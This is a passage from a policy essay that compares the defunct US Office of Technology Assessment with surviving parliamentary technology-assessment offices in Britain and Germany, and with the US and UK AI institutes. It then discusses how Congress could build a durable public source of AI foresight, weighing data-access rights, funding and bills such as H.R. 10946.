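Both Houses agreed in 1992 to fund POST temporarily. Clark won it a three-year extension and then a five-year one, and members reviewed it again before making it permanent from April 2001. By then it had passed three reviews in about ten years. Andrew Miller, a Labour member who had taken part in two of them and become one of POST's keenest defenders, told the House he had taken the decision very seriously because it concerned public money. Members of all three main parties spoke for POST that night, and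 the motion passed without a recorded vote.

POST's notes were short enough to pass one member's "cornflakes test", which meant he could follow them over breakfast. POST published a report on stem cells in June 2000, five months before the Commons debated the subject. When the Northern Ireland committee received a highly technical paper on whether global warming would bring more storms, POST rewrote it in plain language, and the committee based a paragraph of its own report on that version. This rewriting was modest work compared with an OTA assessment, but the committee could use it immediately.

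The same debate showed that POST shared two of OTA's weaknesses. Peter Lilley, a former Conservative minister, admitted that he knew little about POST, then asked why it had never evaluated whether global warming was occurring. Other members called out that it had, and one listed reports going back to 1990. The Defence Committee had also complained that POST sometimes overlapped with other sources of briefing. Duplication had been the main public argument for closing OTA in Washington, but the Conservative spokesman in London called it a matter of coordination that the board could easily sort out. Such complaints evidently do not close an office unless somebody with power is already looking for something to cut.

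Clark wrongly said that OTA closed because it "got bigger and bigger" until it was too expensive to run. Congress had capped OTA's staff for years, and its budget was already shrinking in real terms. But Clark's belief may have helped to keep POST small. In 2000, POST's chairman, Ian Gibson, said three people worked there and asked for only one or two more. EPTA later counted six specialists, a director and two assistants, plus five or six visiting fellows. It could not give a firm figure for POST's budget, because Parliament supplies its offices, computers and training centrally, so closing POST would be a poor way for Parliament to show thrift.

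Some years later, there were suggestions of cutting POST's budget. Scientists, members of the Commons and peers objected, and Adam Afriyie announced in *Parliament Support Science* that the money was safe until April 2015. Afriyie chaired POST's board, so he had good reason to present this as a victory, and the cut may never have been more than a proposal. OTA also had eminent defenders, but congressional leaders in 1995 were unwilling to listen to them.

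Today the politicians on the board roughly reflect the balance of parties in Parliament, according to POST's *About our board*, so the governing party normally has more seats than its rivals. OTA's strict equality between the parties is therefore not essential to survival. The national academies nominate the outside experts, who sit on the board, whereas OTA's outside experts sat on an advisory council that the board could ignore. The board meets every quarter to choose topics. According to EPTA, staff develop most of the proposals, but individual members and committees also make them, and a few have come from the public. A backbencher can therefore suggest a study to POST, which an ordinary member of Congress could not do at OTA.

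### Germany's contract

In Germany, the Christian Democrats proposed a technology assessment office in 1973, while in opposition, but the parties argued about the idea until a Christian Democratic government acted in 1989, according to TAB's *About us*. The governing parties wanted to hire an outside institution. The Social Democrats preferred a unit of about fifteen people inside the Bundestag, and the Greens wanted a foundation run by members and elected experts. The government's majority prevailed, and in August 1990 the Bundestag signed a contract for a three-year pilot with a nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT).

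When the pilot ended in 1993, the Bundestag made the arrangement permanent. The Social Democrats, who had lost the argument over its design, this time joined the governing parties in proposing it. They had seen it working for three years, much as British members had seen POST working.

KIT employs TAB's staff and appoints its head after consulting the Bundestag's research committee. Neither KIT nor the Bundestag may instruct them on their findings. These rules make it hard for a politician to place an aide in the office, as several American senators did at OTA in the 1970s. The scientist Armin Grunwald has been responsible for TAB's results since 2002, under chancellors from both main parties.

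Any committee or parliamentary party can propose a topic, including parties in opposition. TAB comments on whether a study is feasible, and a group with one member from each party then chooses by consensus. The full committee takes the formal decision. The cross-party group also reviews each finished report and recommends whether to publish it. In effect every party can block a study, which protects TAB from political attack better than OTA was protected, but probably also prevents some useful studies, such as one examining a weapon system that a party favours.

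TAB produces much less than OTA did. It has completed more than 200 projects since 1990, or about six a year. Its 2023 budget was about €2.6 million, which also had to cover partner institutes and outside experts (KIT, 2023). OTA cost roughly eight times as much in its last year, not adjusted for inflation. But the Bundestag raised funding for this advice by 25 per cent from 2017, according to KIT's *Bundestag wishes more scientific advice* (2016).

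The contract comes up for renewal every five years, and other institutes can bid for it. In 2023 the committee unanimously chose KIT again, "against strong competition" according to TAB, and the current term runs to August 2028. Regular renewal is an unusual way to protect an advisory office, because it gives critics repeated chances to replace the people running it. It lets a member who thinks the work is slow or slanted ask for a different contractor, or different partners, without attacking technology assessment itself. The Bundestag has changed the partner institutes several times but never the main contractor, so nobody knows how well TAB would cope with a new one.

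Sclove complained that OTA hid its values behind a show of objectivity. TAB, by contrast, says that it discloses and justifies its value judgements. If it does so consistently, a parliamentary office can be open about its values and survive, though the politicians TAB works for have all agreed to each study beforehand.

### Flanders and Denmark

The Flemish parliament, which legislates for the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, had its own institute from 2000. The institute took the name Society and Technology Institute in 2008, and the parliament abolished it from 1 January 2013. Its function and several of its staff moved to the Flemish Institute for Technological Research, a much broader organisation. Amo Houghton's 1995 compromise would have done something very similar for OTA.

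The result resembles the German model in that a research institute does the work. But TAB also has two things that moving analysts to an institute does not by itself create: a contract that names the Bundestag as its client, and a group of Bundestag members who have to meet, choose topics and read the reports.

Denmark's Board of Technology was probably the most admired body of its kind after OTA closed, and in 2010 Sclove held up its citizens' panels as a model for Americans. About two years later it lost its public status and became a private foundation. The foundation kept the name and the expertise but has to find its own income, so it has no guaranteed way to study a subject that matters to parliament if nobody will pay for the work.

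Both bodies were small, but their low cost did not save them. Foreign admiration did not save the Danish body either, just as it had not saved OTA. Still, both places kept more of what they had than Congress did in 1995.

### One client, and one signature

President Nixon created the Office of Net Assessment in 1973, the year OTA received its first funding. The office served as the Pentagon's internal think tank and often hired contractors to do its research. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, ran it for more than forty years under defense secretaries from both parties and retired in January 2015, in his nineties. In 2013 the office survived an attempt to cut it.

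The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had no bipartisan board or committees to satisfy. Its director advised the secretary of defense and his deputy. By Bimber's reasoning, this arrangement should have put the quality of the advice at risk, but it helped the office survive for half a century. In March 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the office on his own authority, without a debate like the one in the House over OTA and without having to persuade a second chamber.

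Hegseth restored the office in October, with a smaller budget and a lower rank. Because the office depends on one person, it can be closed in a day, but it can also be restored without a majority vote. OTA's supporters have been trying to restore their agency for twenty-five years.

### What the survivors share

POST and TAB both began on trial, and their parliaments decided whether to keep them after members had seen some of their work. Both take suggestions from many more people than OTA did, offer publications shorter than a book, and cost little. Politicians from several parties choose their topics.

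Some of these features cannot have been enough on their own. The Flemish and Danish bodies were also small, and OTA's board was more evenly balanced than POST's. The trial period and the wider access seem like better explanations, because they address the low demand that made OTA so vulnerable in 1995. A member who has filled in a questionnaire, sat on a review or proposed a topic is likely to at least know that the office exists, though Lilley showed that even this is not certain.

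Two cases are too few, however, to show whether the British and German offices survived because they were better designed or because they were luckier. Both countries have parliamentary systems, in which the government normally controls the chamber that pays for the advice, so a new majority has less need to make a political point by cutting its own staff. Neither office appears to have faced a leader as determined to close it as Newt Gingrich was to close OTA.

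The lessons drawn from this comparison also depend on when it is made. Anyone making it in 1994 would have ranked OTA as the most successful, since other countries were still copying it. In 2024 the longest-lived body on the list would have been the Office of Net Assessment, and the obvious lesson would have been that a foresight body needs one powerful client and a long-serving director.

A foresight body can also survive by attempting less. A four-page note on what scientists know about stem cells is useful, but it will anger fewer people than OTA's 1988 report on missile defence did. POST's record does not show how it would cope after publishing a report like that.

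### The AI institutes

The British and American governments each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models. The institutes differ from OTA because they belong to the executive and spend much of their time on existing systems. But they serve one purpose OTA's founders had in mind, which is to give a government technical advice that does not come only from the people building the technology.

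Neither institute is protected by a founding law of its own. The British, the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could reorganise it much as they would any other part of a department. The American institute is a division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), inside the Commerce Department.

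The British and American governments have both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The British government replaced it with "security" in 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The same year, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

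In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the American centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. For fiscal 2026 Congress had appropriated up to $10 million. A law would make it harder to abolish the centre outright, but Congress could still refuse to fund it, as it did with OTA in 1995.

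The centre's leadership has been even less secure than its budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

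By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quoted two former officials who said the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both sides may turn out to be right, because the Office of Net Assessment had that kind of access until the person it depended on changed his mind.

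OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is welcome because the centre has few supporters, but the centre is supposed to judge OpenAI's products. OTA's supporters in industry, by contrast, came from many fields.

The British institute was in a far stronger position in late 2026. Its annual budget was about eight times that of the American centre, according to ABC News, and in October the government announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Its scientists were evaluating the latest models and helping to plan for serious incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stepped back for personal reasons in September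 but stayed on as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

At the end of November, the AI Security Institute's directors warned the government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The government published the letter, and Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The letter is foresight in OTA's sense because it describes a possible danger without putting a probability on it.

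The two institutes began in the same year with similar tasks and an equally weak legal basis, so the law cannot explain why only one is thriving. The attitude of the government in power explains it better, which makes the British institute less secure than its budget suggests. Burnham had been prime minister only since July, and the warning suited him because he wanted the G-20 group of large economies to agree on AI when Britain led it in 2027.

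It is not yet known what would happen if the institute published something he did not want to hear, such as a serious fault in a model from a company whose help the government is counting on. The October package, for example, included a new biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

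## What would a public alternative to privately funded AI foresight need?

In 2026, much of the best evidence available to Congress on how fast AI was advancing came from three private groups. Epoch AI collects data on AI models, the computing power behind them and their test scores. METR tests advanced models and studies the companies that build them. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI systems will be able to take over AI research, and became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025. The British and American AI institutes also test models, but they are part of the executive branch.

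All three groups are nonprofits funded mainly by grants and donations, and they have had different ties to AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for a study of the company in autumn 2026, but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Epoch AI has taken a company's money for at least one project, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In January 2025 it explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems, and admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worked at OpenAI until 2024.

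Private money has let these groups work quickly. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or roughly six person-months of work, about as much as OTA put into its quick study of the Moon and Mars. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data, finished on 29 October and published a week later. METR did not have to wait for a committee chairman to request a study or for a board to meet. It can hire specialists without a congressional limit on staff, and appropriators cannot close it.

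But donors and staff choose the subjects. The core goal of METR's new risk work, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), is to judge whether the industry poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of advanced AI. A member of Congress whose district depends on call centres may be more worried about jobs, and METR has no duty to answer questions from Congress. Some groups that want to help lawmakers cannot keep up with AI. The Federation of American Scientists, which offers them technical assistance, says in *I Want My OTA* (2026) that the scale and speed of AI are "a bit much" for its small policy team.

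The three groups also rely on each other's work. METR measured Anthropic's progress partly with the company's own version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The AI Futures Project then based a new forecast largely on METR's estimate. A member who consulted all three might think three independent sources agreed, even though much of the evidence came from one company.

### Evidence that only the companies hold

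Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers use it to compare models, and lawmakers use it to decide which models a law should cover. When a developer does not publish the figure, Epoch AI estimates it. If its researchers know enough about a model's design and training data, they count the operations. Otherwise they estimate the figure from the type of hardware and how the developer used it, which usually requires more assumptions.

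On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that outsiders' public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator commenting in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), halved his guess for one family of Claude models from about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips' worth of computing to about 25,000. He did so by changing his assumptions about the number format Anthropic used in training, how efficiently it ran its chips and how much text it trained on. Any of these assumptions could still be wrong.

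The error matters for legislation. In *Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute*, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a law with 10²⁶ operations as its only threshold could miss some very capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI law, but since June it had recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish thought the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. He acknowledged that Anthropic could not see its rivals' data, so even a leading AI company could not check that comparison.

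Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure, which McCandlish said would hurt it competitively, but the company also chose when to disclose. Willison (2025) records that in March 2025 Anthropic contacted a writer who had just published a piece and told him that its model Sonnet 3.7 had used less than 10²⁶ operations. It issued the general correction 21 months later.

Even close access did not solve the problem for METR. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily have been 1.3 or 3 times. When METR included models from other developers, its measurements gave only 1.4 times. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's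 models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

A reader would want to see the underlying evidence before choosing between them. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose this removal, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redaction had been a much smaller problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

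Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Companies can refuse such access unless a law requires it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that AI legislation include evaluators with "employee-like access".

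### A forecast that changed within three months

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave new dates for an "automated coder", defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's middle estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts "haven't changed much".

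On 10 November, five days after METR published its study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. A company would then rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The group calculated from METR's figures that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4 per cent.

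The AI Futures Project got the news to readers while they could still act on it, and OTA could not have responded so fast. A committee that asked for a full assessment in November 2024 would have received it at about the time of this revision, and any forecast the analysts had finished in August would already have been out of date.

This speed meant less checking. Lifland and colleagues warned that their modelling might contain mistakes, and they could not reach a firm view of why their earlier model had been wrong. OTA would have sent a draft to as many as a hundred reviewers. The November post also called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in AI development, a recommendation that OTA would have avoided. A legislator who opposed a pause might have dismissed the forecast along with the recommendation.

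A public office could publish short updates when the evidence changes and save its long studies for questions that don't depend on a particular date. For example, Congress will need to know who could order a company to stop a dangerous training run, and on what evidence, regardless of whether AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2032. OTA's climate team similarly looked for decisions worth making under any forecast.

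### Three designs

Kate Kohn, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, describes lobbyists for large AI companies taking draft bills around the Capitol. One bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, says that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which would be about 350 people. Kohn and Moran both want OTA back, but the situation they describe does resemble the one Edward Bartlett described in 1963, when committees got most of their advice from people with a stake in the answer.

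Mark Takano introduced the latest bill to revive the office, H.R. 10946, in the last week of October 2026. Its other sponsors were one Republican, Jay Obernolte, and three Democrats, Sean Casten, Bill Foster and Don Beyer. The bill would turn OTA into a Congressional Office of Technology, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, report on important trends in science and technology, and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year.

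The bill does not specify the office's budget. Will gives $6 million as the most recent request. GAO's fiscal 2026 budget is about $240,000 per employee. At that rate, $6 million would pay for about 25 people, and the $20 million that the R Street Institute's coalition asked for in November would pay for about 80. The sponsors introduced the bill with only about two months left in that Congress, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if it does not pass.

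Tudor and Warner (2019) offer a different diagnosis in *The Congressional Futures Office*, concluding that Congress had plenty of technical information but too little "absorptive capacity", meaning the ability to recognise useful knowledge and apply it. They interviewed more than 40 people, most of them current or former members of Congress and their aides, and identified 32 tasks involved in making policy. Of the tasks that required scientific or technical expertise, Congress was doing 17 badly or only sometimes well, including finding the right expert, judging whether a source was credible and noticing a new problem early.

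Tudor and Warner's proposed office would do whatever improved that ability, such as checking the technical content of draft bills at short notice. It would draw mainly on a network of outside experts and keep few subject specialists of its own. A new joint committee of the House and Senate would elect the director, who would decide what services to offer. They thought simply reinstating OTA would be a mistake because of its long reports, narrow clientele and political history. Seven years later, Tudor's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (2026) was more favourable, suggesting that AI might mean it is time to revive OTA.

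Daniel Schuman and Zach Graves propose giving GAO's technology team a board like OTA's. The team already has a staff and a record of published work. But even if GAO accepted the board, any cut to GAO's budget would still affect the team.

### A task in the rules of Congress

CBO was safer than OTA in 1995 partly because Congress had just made CBO's estimates necessary for enforcing a law. If House rules had also required a technology assessment before a vote on, say, a large energy programme, Packard could not have dropped the work so easily. He would have had to change the rule or give the work to somebody else. He might well have chosen GAO, so the rule would probably have done more to protect the assessments than to protect OTA itself.

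Such a rule would have to apply to votes by the whole House or Senate, because a rule that applied only in committee would miss bills that bypass committees. According to Tudor and Warner, roughly 40 per cent of major bills did so in the Congress of 2013–14. The House can also waive its own rules by majority vote, as it might for an urgent bill.

Delay is the larger problem. CBO can express a bill's effect on state budgets as a single figure and compare it with a limit, but an assessor has no such figure for a technology's effect on jobs or privacy. A broad rule would produce many hurried documents, and members whose bills were waiting would blame the office. CBO survives similar complaints because, as Tudor and Warner point out, the House and Senate budget committees sometimes criticise it but want to protect an agency they have influence over.

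A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Congress could require a short technical statement only for bills that set a technical threshold, such as an amount of training compute. The office would say which existing models the threshold covered, how sure it was, and how soon the threshold would become outdated. Anthropic's disclosure suggests such a statement would be useful, and a small staff could probably write one within two weeks.

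### More people who can ask

Board members could get studies from OTA more easily than other members of Congress. Tudor and Warner cite research that found the board approved virtually all of its own members' requests, and that about a quarter of OTA's studies were for committees that a board member chaired. If ordinary members and the minority had also been able to ask for help, more of them would have known what the office did, making its work more "salient" to them, in Goldman's terms.

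This could have changed the result in the Senate, where Hollings lost by 54 votes to 45 and needed only five senators to change sides. Both chambers would then have moved to keep the work going, and the conferees would have found it much harder to remove the money. Party loyalty was strong, and nothing shows that better access would have won over those five senators, but OTA's supporters needed to persuade only a few Republicans in one chamber.

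Letting every member of Congress submit requests would create far more work. If each of the 535 members asked two questions a year, an office of 25 people would have to answer more than 40 per employee, or nearly one a week each. The office would need the right to refuse some requests, and every refusal would disappoint a possible supporter. Members might also request studies mainly to embarrass the other party. OTA kept out many such requests by requiring both a committee's chairman and its senior minority member to agree, and a new office without that rule would need another way to screen them.

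### Quick answers and long studies

Members of Congress often need answers sooner than a formal study can provide them. A Senate aide researching facial recognition told Tudor and Warner that GAO had agreed to do a study but would need six to eight months to staff it. "So I'm doing my own research for now," the aide said. The two-week limit in H.R. 10946 would help aides in that position.

Quick answers would also have helped OTA reach the first-term Republicans of 1995, who had not been in Congress long enough for OTA to finish any full assessment they wanted. However, a faster OTA would have looked more like CRS, which would have given Packard better evidence for his argument that the two did much the same thing.

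The more serious objection is that an office with many users has less time for long-range work, because a member's question about next week's vote will nearly always seem more urgent than a study of something that may happen in ten years. This had happened to OTA by the 1990s, even though only committees could ask for studies.

Tudor and Warner suggest that the office do enough popular work to earn the political support it needs for unpopular work. They sort the possible tasks into three groups. The office should first do those that are both useful and wanted. Others, which they call "constituency-builders", please members without improving policy much. "Capacity-builders", which include looking for problems that nobody has noticed yet, would improve policy but may interest few members.

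This plan is weak because nothing obliges the office to move on to the long-range work. A director who depends on members' goodwill will always have a reason to do them another favour first. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for long-range work would be a better safeguard. OTA's board set such a share in 1977, but committee requests still came to dominate its work. A board can drop its own policy whenever it likes, so Congress would have to put the share in the law. Members would then wait longer for answers, and some would complain.

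The one-year appointments in H.R. 10946 suit short projects better than long ones. An engineer straight from an AI company would know things that a career official did not, but would leave soon after learning the job and could not finish a two-year study. An engineer who planned to return to an AI company would also have a stake in how the office treated that company. The office could keep such engineers away from work on their own employers, but there are so few leading AI companies that it might then have little AI work to give them.

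### How close should politicians be?

The Federation of American Scientists notes that OTA needed most of a decade to earn Congress's trust. By 1995 OTA's findings were already somewhat independent of its board. More independence from the board would probably not have saved the office, because Republicans who thought it was liberal blamed its staff rather than its board.

An office kept at a distance from politicians would also have fewer people with a reason to defend it. Stevens and Hatch supported OTA in 1995 despite the missile defence dispute, perhaps because they had spent years on its board.

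Under Tudor and Warner's design, politicians would elect the director but would not approve each study. Tudor and Warner reasonably argue that a board with control over projects could now deadlock, and that OTA's board became its main client. But they would draw the joint committee from the House and Senate science committees, whose members they expect to protect the office. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, opposed OTA. Depending on who sat on the joint committee, he or his allies might have helped choose the office's director.

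The board Schuman and Graves propose would bring politicians closer to GAO's technology team. The team has few supporters in Congress, so it has more to gain from a board than OTA did by the end. The board could approve subjects and check that the team had consulted all sides, as OTA's board did, but it should have no say over hiring or conclusions. Even so, some auditors would probably worry that politicians who could steer the technology team would later want to steer audits.

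### A right to see the evidence

OTA already had a legal right to information from federal agencies. Stronger powers to obtain information would have changed little in 1995, because Congress did not close OTA for lack of data. Such powers matter much more for AI, since companies, not the government, hold most of the important evidence.

Congress could require the largest developers to give a public office figures such as the training compute of each new model and the share of research that AI carries out. The office could then check the figures and publish totals without revealing how any company trains its models. Private forecasters such as Epoch AI would no longer have to guess at these totals.

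Companies would reasonably worry about leaks. A rival that learned a company's methods could catch up, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for an advanced model. Every official with access would add to that risk. OTA faced a similar worry over its 1984 missile defence paper.

Companies would also want to remove sensitive passages before publication. METR's arrangement is a useful model because readers at least learned that something was missing and whether the findings depended on it. A public office would also need a time limit on these reviews. The Pentagon's security check delayed OTA's 1988 report by nearly a year, and a similar delay could leave a report on AI out of date.

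A legal right to data could also make companies less helpful in other ways. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic at the company's invitation, and people may talk more freely to an invited guest than to an office with subpoena powers. The data would not settle every question either. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that neither METR nor the company's own researchers were sure how to put it together.

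### Would Congress use the advice?

Better evidence is of little use if members of Congress and their staff don't have time to read it. Tudor and Warner count more than 1,800 think tanks in the United States in 2019, and report that members and their aides opened CRS products more than 658,000 times in 2017. But Congress had fewer people to use this material. Between 1985 and 2015, congressional committees lost 35 per cent of their staff, and the House and Senate science committees lost 42 per cent. Over the same period, CRS shrank by 29 per cent and GAO by 41 per cent.

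On these figures, Congress might do better to spend the money on committee staff. The $20 million that would pay for an office of about 80 people could instead add a similar number of committee aides, who would be present when members amended a bill and would not need to persuade anyone to read a report.

But committee aides work for a chairman or a senior minority member. By Bimber's reasoning, they have an incentive to supply arguments for their employer, and members on the other side have little reason to trust them. They also could not easily hold confidential data from AI companies on behalf of the whole Congress. More aides would make a public office more useful but could not replace it.

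The objection is stronger against an office that mainly publishes books than against one that reads draft bills, explains other people's research and tells a member of Congress which of two conflicting forecasts rests on better evidence. Goldman calls this work "boundary spanning", by which she means finding out what evidence decision-makers need and when they need it, and building the relationships that get it to them. OTA's staff did some of it informally. H.R. 10946 and the Congressional Futures Office would both make it a larger part of the job.

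### Money and later majorities

To close OTA in 1995, its opponents only had to leave its appropriation out of a bill. If Congress had given the office five years of funding in 1993, they would have had to pass a law taking the money back, and in June 1995 they did not have the votes for that in the House.

The conferees could still have cancelled the five-year funding in the spending bill that ended OTA. The House passed that bill with 305 votes, and President Clinton vetoed it over its timing but later signed an identical one. If the conferees had left the funding in place, it would have run out in 1998, when Republicans still controlled both chambers and Gingrich was still Speaker. OTA would have had more time to find new supporters, but no guarantee of another five years.

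Longer funding also makes it harder for Congress to correct a badly run office. In 1977, when OTA was badly run, appropriators used its budget to force it to shrink. With five years of funding, OTA could have ignored them. The German parliament's five-year contract avoids this problem because members can replace the people doing the work without ending it. An American version would suit a research institute better than an office inside Congress, and the institute would need to be independent of AI companies.

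A later majority could repeal any law that protects a public office, and a hostile Congress could keep the office open but underfund it. Even GAO, with a founding law and thousands of employees, has had to fight off deep cuts. Private groups do not face this danger, which is a good reason for them to continue alongside any public office.

Congress can make such an office harder to close. It could fund the office for several years at a time, give it a required task, or make companies give it data. Any of these would force opponents to change a law or a rule, whereas in 1995 they only had to leave a line out of a budget. Opponents might still win, but they would have to ask other members to vote on the question directly. When the House did so on 22 June 1995, it chose to keep OTA's work going.
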